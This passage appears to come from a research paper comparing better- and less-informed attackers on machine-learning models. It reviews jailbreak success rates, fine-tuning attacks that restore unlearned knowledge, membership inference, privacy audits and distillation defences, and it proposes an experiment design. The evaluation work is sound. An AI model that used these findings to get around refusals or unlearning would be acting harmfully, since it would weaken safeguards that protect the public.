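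The white-box attacks did better on average against four of the five models, though by less than a percentage point on two of them. Across all five, the white-box attacks averaged 42.3% and the black-box attacks 36.8%.

Most of that lead comes from losing fewer of the harmful answers the model would have given to the plain request, rather than from getting past more refusals. Some attacks lose these answers because they rewrite the request so heavily that the model no longer understands it. The black-box attacks produced new harmful answers in 21.2% of cases and lost existing ones in 20.3%. For the white-box attacks, the figures were 22.5% and 16.1%. New harmful answers therefore account for only 1.3 points of the lead of about 5.5.

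On Ministral-8B and Yi-1.5-6B, both kinds of attack did worse on average than making the request directly. Any attacker can make the request directly, so these averages are a poor guide to V. The best attack in each group is more informative, and it shows a large inversion on Qwen3-8B, where the best black-box attack succeeded on 97% of requests and the best white-box attack on 78%. But an attacker with the parameters can also use all 16 black-box attacks, so V is at least 97% for that attacker, and could be higher if the white-box attacks succeed on any of the remaining requests.

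The ranking on Llama-3.1-8B is also uncertain. In the main test, the best white-box attack beat the best black-box attack by 98% to 90%. But when Hong and colleagues ran the black-box attack three more times on the same requests, it succeeded every time. They don't report repeating the white-box attack in the same way. They also tested 16 black-box attacks and only four white-box ones, so the black-box group had more chances to include one that suited a given model.

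Some details of an attack matter more than the type of access. One of the black-box attacks uses a second language model to help write its prompts, and its success rate against Qwen3-8B ranged from 27% to 61% depending only on which helper model it used. An attacker who tried all four helpers on each request would have succeeded at least once on 88% of requests. The scoring method can also matter more than access. The success rate reported by one automated judge for the same answers changed by 71 to 87 points when the judge was given the original request instead of the rewritten prompt.

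The study also tested six models through online services, using only the black-box attacks. The average success rate was 26.5%, compared with 36.8% on the other five models. This doesn't show that withholding the parameters protects a model, because the hosted models also answered fewer harmful requests without an attack, 10.3% compared with 36.0%. The share of new harmful answers was 20.4% in one group and 21.2% in the other, a difference within sampling error.

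All four white-box attacks in the study use the parameters only to write better prompts. Unlike someone who can only send prompts, someone who has the parameters can also retrain their copy to stop refusing. Hong and colleagues didn't test this, so their comparison covers only part of what access to the parameters makes possible.

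## Does the success rate in one setting predict the rate in another?

Suppose a label-only attack works 40% of the time, and the model's owner wants to know what would happen if the parameters leaked. The owner might conclude that an attacker with the parameters would also have some success (implication), that this attacker would succeed about 40% of the time (prediction), or that the defence that tested best against the label-only attack would still be the best after a leak (ranking). One of these claims can be true while the others are false.

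Here are invented success rates for the best attacks on four defences:

| Defence | Attacker sees labels | Attacker has the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 95% |
| B | 20% | 60% |
| C | 30% | 35% |
| D | 40% | 70% |

Against all four defences, an attacker with the parameters does at least as well as one who sees only labels, so success with labels implies success with the parameters. But the label-only success rate doesn't predict the rate with the parameters, which is 5 points higher against defence C and 85 points higher against defence A. It doesn't predict how the defences rank either. An owner who chose A because it did best against the label-only attack would have the worst of the four defences if the parameters leaked.

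Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For these four defences it is −0.4.

The defences can also keep the same order when the rates in one setting don't predict the rates in the other. If the rates in the last column were 50%, 51%, 52% and 99%, the order would match the label-only order, but the owner could not have predicted the 99% for defence D from the evenly spaced label-only rates.

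Where its conditions hold, the superset argument shows only that the best attack with more information succeeds at least as often as the best attack with less. If the best label-only attack succeeds 95% of the time, the best attack with the parameters succeeds between 95% and 100% of the time. A high success rate in the least-informed setting is therefore a good forecast for better-informed attackers, but a low rate predicts little because it leaves a wide range possible.

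### From changing a model to prompting it

Someone who has a language model's parameters can change the model itself as well as its prompts. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the success of attacks that change the model predicts the success of attacks that change only the input.

Their main experiment was on unlearning, which is further training meant to remove certain knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. They used eight unlearning methods to remove potentially dangerous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model whose parameters are public. They saved eight versions of the model for each method and added one released by other researchers, for a total of 65. They measured how much of the knowledge an attack could bring back with a multiple-choice test on which guessing would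 score about 25%.

Five of the attacks changed only the text given to the model. The other six changed the model itself by disturbing its internal signals, deleting some of its parameters or fine-tuning it (a short round of extra training). The comparison is therefore between attackers who can change only the input and attackers who can also change the model. It isn't between black-box and white-box access, because two of the five input attacks used the model's gradients.

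For each model, Che and colleagues compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five input attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. When they repeated the comparison with an input attack that the UK AI Security Institute had developed and kept secret from most of the team, fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about the work, Casper (2025) argued that evaluators should therefore run fine-tuning attacks even on models whose parameters will stay secret, to get a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve.

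The estimate is cautious, but it isn't precise. These are the test scores for the best version from each unlearning method, where a lower score means the knowledge stayed hidden:

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
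| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |

Using the tampering scores to predict the input scores would have given an overestimate for every method, by more than 20 points for all but TAR. Using the input scores to predict the tampering scores would have worked even less well, because RR and TAR scored within a point of each other against input attacks, but under tampering RR rose to 66% and TAR only to 36%.

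The ranking of the methods also changes between the two kinds of attack. GradDiff was the best of the eight against input attacks and the second worst against tampering, and the rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.16. These comparisons are tentative because several methods are only a point or two apart, and the GradDiff and TAR models had trouble writing fluent text, but the rankings still differ when those two are left out. The increases in score under the two kinds of attack have a positive correlation of about 0.4, but it turns negative without ELM and TAR.

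Across all 65 models, Che and colleagues found that those more vulnerable to some kinds of tampering (disturbed signals, deleted parameters or fine-tuning on harmless text) also tended to be more vulnerable to input attacks. The researchers don't treat these correlations as formal tests, since the models aren't independent. The pattern was less regular for fine-tuning on biology text, which gave the cautious estimates, and variants of that fine-tuning differed a lot even from each other.

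The best predictor of an input attack's success was usually another input attack, and correlations among the five input attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97. When Che and colleagues combined several attacks to predict the worst result from any input attack, adding tampering attacks improved the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 in one comparison. Tampering attacks didn't consistently help predict the average result from input attacks. They also poorly predicted how the models would do on a different biology test from the UK AI Security Institute, so a forecast that works for one task may not work for another.

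A smaller experiment tested jailbreaks on nine variants of the same Llama model. With so few models, the researchers found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and input attacks. Fine-tuning beat the best input attack on every variant except one, which its makers had trained to comply with any request. Tampering also failed to beat input attacks on the biology test when used on the original Llama model, before any unlearning. The best input attack scored 75% and the best tampering attack 71%. Fine-tuning seems to do better mainly when there is a defence for it to undo.

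Whether the estimate is cautious also depends on which input attacks evaluators compare it with. Che and colleagues tried Cascade, a commercial attack that uses a conversation instead of a single prompt. Across the nine models, the success of tampering correlated with Cascade's success but generally didn't exceed it, so the fine-tuning result was not an upper limit on what prompts could do.

All of these forecasts use attacks with more access to predict the success of attacks with less, which is the reverse of the prediction in dispute. A correlation can be used in either direction, so an evaluator could in principle use input attacks to estimate how well the milder kinds of tampering would work. But the cautious estimate can't be reversed, because if fine-tuning usually does better than prompting, a low score for prompting doesn't show how much better fine-tuning would do.

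### Membership attacks that change places

*ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence in the disputed direction. It compared membership attacks when the attacker knew a lot about how the owner had trained the model and when the attacker didn't.

One of the attacks was LiRA, which works well only if the attacker trains the reference models in much the same way as the owner trained the target model. In the full-knowledge setting, the attacker knows the training settings and the share of candidate records that are members, and knows that the non-members come from the same distribution as the members. Golbari and colleagues then took away all three kinds of knowledge.

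Their own attack, ImpMIA, trains no reference models but needs the target's parameters. Like the reconstruction attack Bias-Rec, it relies on a theory in which the finished parameters are approximately a weighted sum,

θ = λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₙgₙ,

with one term for each training record. Here θ is the list of parameters. Each g is the gradient, with respect to the parameters, of the model's margin on that record, meaning its score for the right answer minus its highest score for a wrong one. The attacker can calculate g for any candidate record, so only the weights λ are unknown. ImpMIA looks for the weights that best rebuild θ from all the candidates, and a large weight suggests that the record was in the training data. In theory, only members close to the boundary between two answers get large weights, so the attack can't find most members.

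The table gives the share of members each attack found while wrongly flagging 0.01% of non-members. Each figure is an average over five target models.

| Images | LiRA, full knowledge | ImpMIA, full knowledge | LiRA, without it | ImpMIA, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.28% | 1.48% | 0.55% | 2.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.26% | 9.66% | 7.90% | 14.86% |
| CINIC-10 | 7.59% | 3.67% | 2.27% | 5.32% |

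LiRA did better than ImpMIA on all three collections with full knowledge, and ImpMIA did better without it. A researcher who chose between them by testing in the less-informed setting would have picked ImpMIA, which found less than half as many members as LiRA in the better-informed setting.

LiRA worked to some extent without full knowledge and better with it, but its success rate in one setting was a poor predictor of its rate in the other. Full knowledge roughly tripled LiRA's success on CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10 but multiplied it by nearly ten on CIFAR-10, so no single conversion factor would have worked. The ranking of the three targets was the same in both settings; by LiRA's results, CIFAR-100 models were the most vulnerable and CIFAR-10 models the least. However, the ranking of the two attacks in the same experiment changed between settings.

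Golbari and colleagues also removed the three kinds of knowledge one at a time. On CINIC-10, LiRA stayed ahead at the 0.01% level each time. Its success rate fell the most, from 7.59% to 3.73%, when some non-members came from a different source. On CIFAR-10, that change alone put ImpMIA slightly ahead, by 2.14% to 1.94%.

ImpMIA's apparent improvement without the knowledge comes partly from the scoring. The pool of candidates grew from 50,000 images to 80,000, most of them from another source, and the number of non-members rose from 25,000 to 55,000. Wrongly flagging 0.01% of the non-members therefore means about five mistakes instead of two. When the researchers allowed no mistakes, losing the knowledge hardly changed ImpMIA's result on CINIC-10, which went from 2.28% to 2.47%, but LiRA's fell from 5.03% to 0.66%, so the ranking still reversed. By AUC, LiRA stayed ahead on CINIC-10, scoring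 0.86 to ImpMIA's 0.82 with full knowledge and 0.88 to 0.87 without it.

The test without that knowledge may also have favoured ImpMIA. Golbari and colleagues tuned ImpMIA in that setting. They trained LiRA's reference models with a tenth of the right learning rate and a quarter of the right number of passes through the data, and a careful attacker might have guessed better. ImpMIA also works best when the candidates include most of the training data. On CIFAR-10, when the candidates included only a tenth of the training data, the two attacks performed about equally well at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

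In one case, an attack did better with the wrong training settings than with the right ones. RMIA, which also uses reference models, found 0.92% of members on CINIC-10 with the wrong settings and 0.24% with the right ones. The gap is only about twice its standard error, and Golbari and colleagues report that RMIA is very sensitive to details of training. If the effect is real, the better-informed attacker could use the wrong settings on purpose.

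### Audits with attackers of graded strength

With differential privacy, researchers can compare several levels of access against a proven limit. If δ is negligible, no attacker can flag members more than e^ε times as often as non-members. An auditor can use this limit to find a lower bound on ε by running an attack, dividing the share of members it flags by the share of non-members it flags, and taking the natural logarithm. If an attack flags 30% of members and 1% of non-members, ε is at least ln 30, or about 3.4, before allowing for sampling error.

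In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) ran audits of this kind for a series of increasingly powerful attackers. The strongest, who could interfere with the training process, reached the proven limit. Attacks were much weaker under more realistic restrictions. This could mean that restricted attackers can't learn much, or that nobody had yet found the best attack for them.

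Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) found in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* that better attacks could close much of the gap. Their audit used only the finished model's outputs. For models with a proven limit of ε = 10, it measured 7.21 on a collection of handwritten digits and 6.95 on CIFAR-10 when the training set had 1,000 records. On the full datasets, it measured 6.48 and 4.96.

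These numbers are logarithms, so the remaining gap is larger than it looks. A value of 4.96 means the attack flagged members about 140 times as often as non-members, while the proven limit allows about 22,000 times. The auditors also chose the model's starting parameters to make it as vulnerable as possible, which an ordinary user can't do, so part of the improvement came from giving the attacker more control. Even so, the earlier black-box results understated how much a model's outputs can reveal.

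### Rankings under different budgets

Most studies compare only a few attacks, so a change in the ranking might be due to one or two unusual methods. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) compared 576 attacks in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*. They broke well-known attacks on classifiers into interchangeable parts, such as the loss an attack uses and the way it chooses its next step, and combined the parts in every possible way. All but eight of the 576 were new.

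Every attacker in the study had the model's parameters, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of information. It varied how to count the cost of an attack, which data the model worked on, and whether the model had a defence. The cost was

size of the change + θ × computing time.

Sheatsley and colleagues measured the size of a change in three ways: the number of features altered, the overall distance from the original, and the largest change to any one feature. They varied θ, the weight given to time, from 0, where time is ignored, to 2. For each setting, they found the lowest model accuracy that any of the 576 attacks achieved at each budget of change and time, then ranked the attacks by how closely they matched those accuracies across all budgets. No single attack was best at every budget.

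On handwritten digits, changing θ left the rankings fairly similar if the measure of size stayed the same, although counting time at all made a clear difference when size meant the number of altered features. Changing the measure of size disrupted the rankings more. Rankings from CIFAR-10 didn't carry over to any of the other six datasets, which included network traffic and malware. But rankings from one network traffic dataset carried over almost perfectly to the other when size meant the largest change to any one feature.

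The most striking change came from adding a defence. Sheatsley and colleagues identified the ten best attacks on an undefended digit classifier, with size measured by overall distance and time left out. On a classifier with adversarial training, those ten had a median rank of 445 out of 576. Ten attacks picked at random would typically have a median rank of about 288, so choosing at random would have worked better than using the original ranking. This is a single example that the researchers chose because the effect was large, and the effect was smaller in many other settings.

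They also tested how much each part of an attack mattered, using 1,690 comparisons, such as one loss against another on a given dataset. Only 334 of the results changed by 10 points or more when the model had a defence. Most of what makes an attack good seems to stay the same when a defence is added, but a few parts matter enough to change the ranking of attacks. On CIFAR-10, for example, the loss used to train the model became a much better choice for the attacker once the model had a defence.

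Rankings can change with the measure of success, even if the attacker and the model stay the same. Sheatsley and colleagues first ranked attacks by the size of the change needed to bring accuracy below 1%. Two established attacks, DeepFool and FAB, cut the digit classifier's accuracy steeply with almost no change to the images, but never got it below 1%. They therefore ranked 136th and 137th out of 192 attacks of their type, although the researchers considered both clearly superior from the full results.

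### One defence, several verdicts

Even within one setting, an attack's success rate depends on how fully the attacker uses what the setting allows. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) studied this for distillation, where someone trains a "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher" model. Companies that sell access to a model may want to stop customers from copying its abilities this way. Some defences alter the teacher's answers so that they remain useful to read but make poor training data.

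Libon and colleagues describe an attacker by how many queries the attacker can make, how many different prompts they have, and which features of the service they can use. Earlier evaluations of these defences mostly assumed that the attacker sends each prompt once and trains the student on the responses. In that setting, a defence called antidistillation sampling had cut the student's accuracy on school mathematics problems by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%.

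Libon and colleagues first kept the original setting but let the attacker tidy up the collected answers before training. This needs no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence, but it recovered much of the lost accuracy. In the original evaluation, at the stronger levels of the defence, the student did worse than if it had never seen the teacher's answers, so an attacker would have had no reason to use them. After tidying, the answers improved the student at every level the researchers considered practical, which changed the conclusion about the defence even though the attacker had gained no information or access.

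They then allowed more queries on the same 5,231 prompts, so that the attacker could ask again when an answer was wrong. With twice as many queries as prompts, the student almost fully recovered at the three weakest levels of the defence. At the stronger levels, it needed more queries.

Libon and colleagues suggest that a fair test should allow an attacker at least as many attempts as honest customers, who have to ask again because the defence makes some answers wrong. A stronger defence makes more answers wrong, so the attacker should get more queries. From their other measurements, the researchers estimate that with this allowance the student would recover almost completely at the stronger levels too, but they didn't test this directly. They also left out the hardest problems when calculating the allowance, so the true number of queries would be higher.

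Finally, they gave the attacker one more input feature, which some commercial services offer and others have removed. The student's accuracy rose by about five more percentage points, and with enough queries it almost fully recovered at every practical level of the defence. The experiment covers one defence, one set of problems and one pair of models, so it can't test whether a ranking of defences would hold. But a provider that offers this feature could not have forecast the outcome from the original evaluation, because the attacker there lacked the feature and didn't make full use of the access it had.

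## What experiment would settle the dispute

Most published comparisons between better-informed and less-informed attackers change several things at once, such as the target model, the limits on the attack or the effort spent tuning it. A decisive experiment would change only the attacker's information. It would also measure how well an attacker does when they have to choose one of several attacks.

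The closest existing experiment is a series of privacy audits by Nasr and colleagues, who ran most of their attacks 1,000 times. The audits had six settings, ranging from an attacker who could only query the finished model to one who also controlled the dataset and interfered with every step of training. One step in the series changed only the attacker's information, by revealing every intermediate version of the model as well as the finished one, and it made the attack hardly any stronger. Most of the other steps gave the attacker more power to interfere, so they don't isolate the effect of information.

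### Targets, goal and scoring

The researchers begin by fixing the target models, the attacker's goal and the scoring rule, because a change in scoring can by itself make the attack with less information look stronger. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a comparison in which a jailbreak that uses the model's parameters succeeded on 31% of harmful requests, and one that only varies the settings for how the model picks its words succeeded on 89%. But the 31% came from one answer per request, and the 89% from the most promising of 392 answers. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try would have a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 tries.

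If another model judges the answers, its mistakes can also create a difference. Suppose the judge accepts a share t of real successes and a share f of failures. An attack with a true success rate of p then has an expected measured rate of

tp + f(1 − p).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Running more trials would not close this gap, which arises if the judge accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures for the first system, but 76% and 16% for the second.

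Chouldechova and colleagues warn that prompts containing meaningless strings of characters may provoke confused answers that judges mistake for successes. Some attacks that use the model's parameters produce such prompts, so these mistakes could make access to the parameters look more valuable than it is. Researchers should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions for each attack and setting.

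### Changing one kind of information

Fenaux and Kerschbaum sort an attacker's knowledge into information about the model, the data, the training method and the defence. Each step in the experiment should add to only one of these. An experiment on membership inference, for example, could test three levels of access (labels, scores and parameters) with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 reference records. Each larger set of records has to contain the smaller ones, or the settings aren't nested.

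Testing every combination gives nine settings and 12 single steps between neighbours. This grid is worth the extra work because the value of one kind of information may depend on the others. Fenaux and Kerschbaum surveyed attacks on image classifiers and concluded that knowledge of the data and the training method matters little to attackers who have the parameters, but a great deal to those who rely on transfer attacks. The papers they surveyed used different models and limits, whereas a grid would test this conclusion directly.

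Each setting's description must also include knowledge that researchers tend to take for granted. Fenaux and Kerschbaum found that most of the transfer attacks whose results they compared used the owner's training method, and that the papers didn't say so explicitly. If only the supposedly less-informed attacker has this knowledge, the settings aren't nested. In their survey, they also found no attack that used information about a defence, so adding such information to a series of settings would be new.

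### Equal effort

Every attacker gets the same limits on queries, computing and tuning. Queries and distinct prompts need separate limits, since asking again about the same prompt is much easier than finding a good new one. Libon and colleagues don't count the attacker's own computing because a provider can't restrict it. A test of whether more information helps has to limit computing too, or the better-informed attack might win only because it ran longer.

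Tuning needs the same care, because Picek and colleagues needed only a third as many attack traces when they tried 50 networks instead of five. The old and new attacks should get the same number of tuning runs, though an attack with more options may need more runs to reach its best. Reporting results after 5, 25 and 50 runs would show whether the new attack is still catching up. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking a single run in a similar way, by doubling the number of steps. If the success rate rises, the attack hadn't finished.

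The comparison should also include a simple attack with the same number of attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model, also taking the best result from about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is uncertain, but most of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repetition.

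### Old attacks and new ones

In each setting where the attacker has more information, the researchers rerun every attack from the settings with less, unchanged. Copying the old results would be quicker, but rerunning the attacks is a useful check. If a label-only attack falls from 60% to 50% when the attacker also receives scores, either something other than the information has changed or the difference is due to chance.

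They then add attacks designed for the new information, and test these on models where the information is known to help. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying any new attack on a deliberately broken model. The researchers could build models that reveal membership through their parameters but not through their outputs. If the new attacks can't find this planted weakness, their failure on ordinary models is little evidence that the extra information doesn't help. Nasr and colleagues used their strongest setting as this kind of check. If their attack had fallen short of the proven limit even there, they would have had no hope of getting close to the true risk in the weaker settings.

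### Choosing without the answers

At each step, the researchers report the success rate of each attack and the success rate of an attacker who has all the attacks and chooses among them using only the evidence available in that setting. The researchers must fix the rule for choosing before they see any results on the targets.

For adversarial examples, the evidence includes whether each attempt worked, within the query limit. For membership inference, it comes only from practice models.

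Here is an invented example of membership inference, in which an attacker who had only labels now also receives scores:

| Method | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Old attack, using labels | 60% |
| New attack, using scores | 55% |
| Attacker who chooses by results on practice models | 59% |
| Whichever attack was right, chosen afterwards for each record | 82% |

The third row assumes that the practice models favour the old attack 80% of the time. The last row assumes that the two attacks make independent errors, so both are wrong on 0.40 × 0.45 = 18% of records.

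No real attacker could achieve the 82%, because choosing this way requires knowing who the members are. Adding a coin toss as a third attack would raise the figure to 91%, although the coin contains no information. Under this scoring, an extra attack can turn a failure into a success but never the reverse. The better-informed attacker has all the old attacks plus some new ones, so their score can't be lower, and the superset argument would be true by construction, whatever the new information was worth.

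Counting an image as a success if any attack works on it can't settle this dispute, because that method could never show an attack with less information beating one with more. Carlini and colleagues recommend the method, and it suits a defender who wants to know the worst case.

Picking the attack with the highest overall success rate on the targets is a milder version of the same mistake. If ten attacks all have a true success rate of 50% and the researchers test each on a separate set of 385 targets, the best will score about 54% on average. Nasr and colleagues tried two ways of combining a record's losses across the intermediate models and used whichever gave the better attack. The better choice depended on ε, so an attacker in the proposed experiment would have to choose between them using practice models.

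The experiment would measure how much an attacker loses by choosing without the answers. Chouldechova and colleagues found only a modest loss when a separate scoring model, instead of the final judge, picked the best of many answers. However, that scoring model had the same kind of training as the judge, and most attackers would have less reliable evidence.

### How many trials

Suppose an attack succeeds 50% of the time in one setting and 60% in the next. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the test's "power"). The number of independent trials needed in each setting is about

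(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a difference of five percentage points instead of ten would take about 1,560 trials in each setting.

Running both attacks on the same targets can reduce this number, because targets on which both succeed or both fail don't help to separate them. If b is the share of targets on which only the new attack works and c the share on which only the old one does, the number of targets needed is about

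7.85 × (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)².

With b = 15% and c = 5%, about 150 targets are enough to detect the ten-point difference. If the two attacks succeed independently of each other, b is 30% and c is 20%, and the formula gives 385 again. Pairing therefore helps only if the attacks tend to succeed on the same targets.

The trials also have to be independent. Testing 100 records on each of ten models gives 1,000 results, but some models are easier to attack than others. If results from the same model have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 results are worth only about

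1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 92

independent ones for a conclusion about models in general. More records from the same ten models could never raise this above 100. The researchers need more models, trained with different data and random seeds, and should repeat the attacks' own random choices too.

Testing all 12 steps in the grid increases the risk of a false alarm. A simple correction divides the 5% by 12, which raises the number of unpaired trials needed to detect a ten-point difference to about 675 in each setting. That requires a lot of computing time when every trial involves training a model. Nasr and colleagues used 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time on the trials for their least powerful attacker.

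### How many defences

These trials would show whether success carries over to a richer setting. Testing whether a success rate in one setting predicts the rate or the ranking in another would require multiple defences, because each defence provides only one pair of rates. More trials on a single defence would only measure that pair more precisely.

Suppose the rates in two settings have a correlation of 0.6 across eight defences. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to 0.92, so the true correlation could be slightly negative or strongly positive. With 30 defences, the interval narrows to between about 0.31 and 0.79. Several versions of one defence don't count as several defences, because they are likely to share a weakness.

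The researchers would use some of the defences to work out a rule that predicts one rate from the other, then test the rule on the rest. The rule is useful only if its errors are smaller than those from guessing the average rate every time.

### What the results would mean

For any one step, the results could follow four patterns:

| Pattern | Particular attacks | Attacker who chooses | Meaning |
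|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gains | New attacks beat the old ones | Does better than before | Attackers can use the information, and the old success rate underestimates the new one |
| Plateau | New attacks do about as well as the old ones | Does about as well as before | These attacks gain little from the information within this budget |
| Inversion removed by fallback | A new attack does worse than an old one | Does at least as well as before | The new attack is poor, but the attacker can tell and uses the old one |
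| Inversion that remains | A new attack does worse than an old one | Does worse than before | Having more information and more options has harmed the attacker |

The last pattern would be the best evidence for the sceptics, provided the settings are nested and the loss is too large to be chance. It would show that attackers who choose an attack in a reasonable way don't always stick to the old one. It wouldn't refute the superset argument, since an attacker who did stick to the old attack would have done as well as before.

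The researchers could then look for the cause by giving the attacker more practice models. If the inversion disappears, the attacker had too little evidence to choose well, and methods from monotone learning might help. If it persists, the practice models probably differ from the targets in some way that matters.

### Plateaus and proven limits

A plateau can't prove that the extra information is useless. With 385 unpaired trials in each setting and success rates near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about plus or minus seven points, so the information could raise these attacks' success rates by several points without the experiment detecting it. More trials would narrow the interval, but someone might still invent a much better attack that uses the information.

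Steady gains likewise show only that known attacks benefit from the information. An undiscovered attack might do just as well without it. To draw conclusions about V, the success rate of the best possible attack, the researchers need a proven upper limit as well as measured rates.

In the earlier differential privacy example, the label-only rate is 60% and the proven limit is about 73%, so the parameters can add at most about 13 points to V. A proof that they add nothing would have to lower the limit to the best possible label-only rate.

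One way to show that extra information helps an attacker is to prove a limit on how well any attacker can do without it. If no attacker with 1,000 reference records can exceed 55%, and an attack with 100,000 records reaches 70%, the extra records raise V by at least 15 points. The sample-complexity bound for published averages is a limit of this kind.

When an attack finds less leakage than a proven limit allows, the attack may be too weak or the limit too loose. On a CIFAR-10 model with a proven limit of ε = 4, the query-only attack of Nasr and colleagues flagged 1.7% of members and 0.2% of non-members, which established only that ε was at least 0.31. Their strongest attacker reached the proven limit, so nobody can lower it without assuming a weaker attacker. The best query-only attack might still do much better than theirs.

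Too few trials can also leave a gap between the measured ε and the proven limit. With 1,000 trials, Nasr and colleagues could not have established an ε above 5.60 even with a perfect attack, so the attack would have appeared to fall well short of a proven limit of 10.

### What existing guidelines require

Published guidelines already include much of this design. For defences of classifiers, Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to:

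- state the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities;
- adapt the attacks to the defence and report all their settings;
- run transfer and query-only attacks alongside white-box ones;
- investigate any image on which only the less-informed attack works;
- consider whether a proof of robustness is possible.

They warn against following the list mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item.

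For side-channel attacks, Picek and colleagues also count tuning runs, and they recommend averaging results over several repetitions of the whole procedure. Libon and colleagues want papers proposing a defence against distillation to report results for several kinds of attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining exactly what a success rate measures and checking the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack where that accuracy might differ.

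None of these guidelines requires evaluators to report how often an attacker succeeds when they must choose among attacks without knowing the true answers. The guidelines also don't require evaluators to test enough defences to find out whether results in one setting predict results in another.
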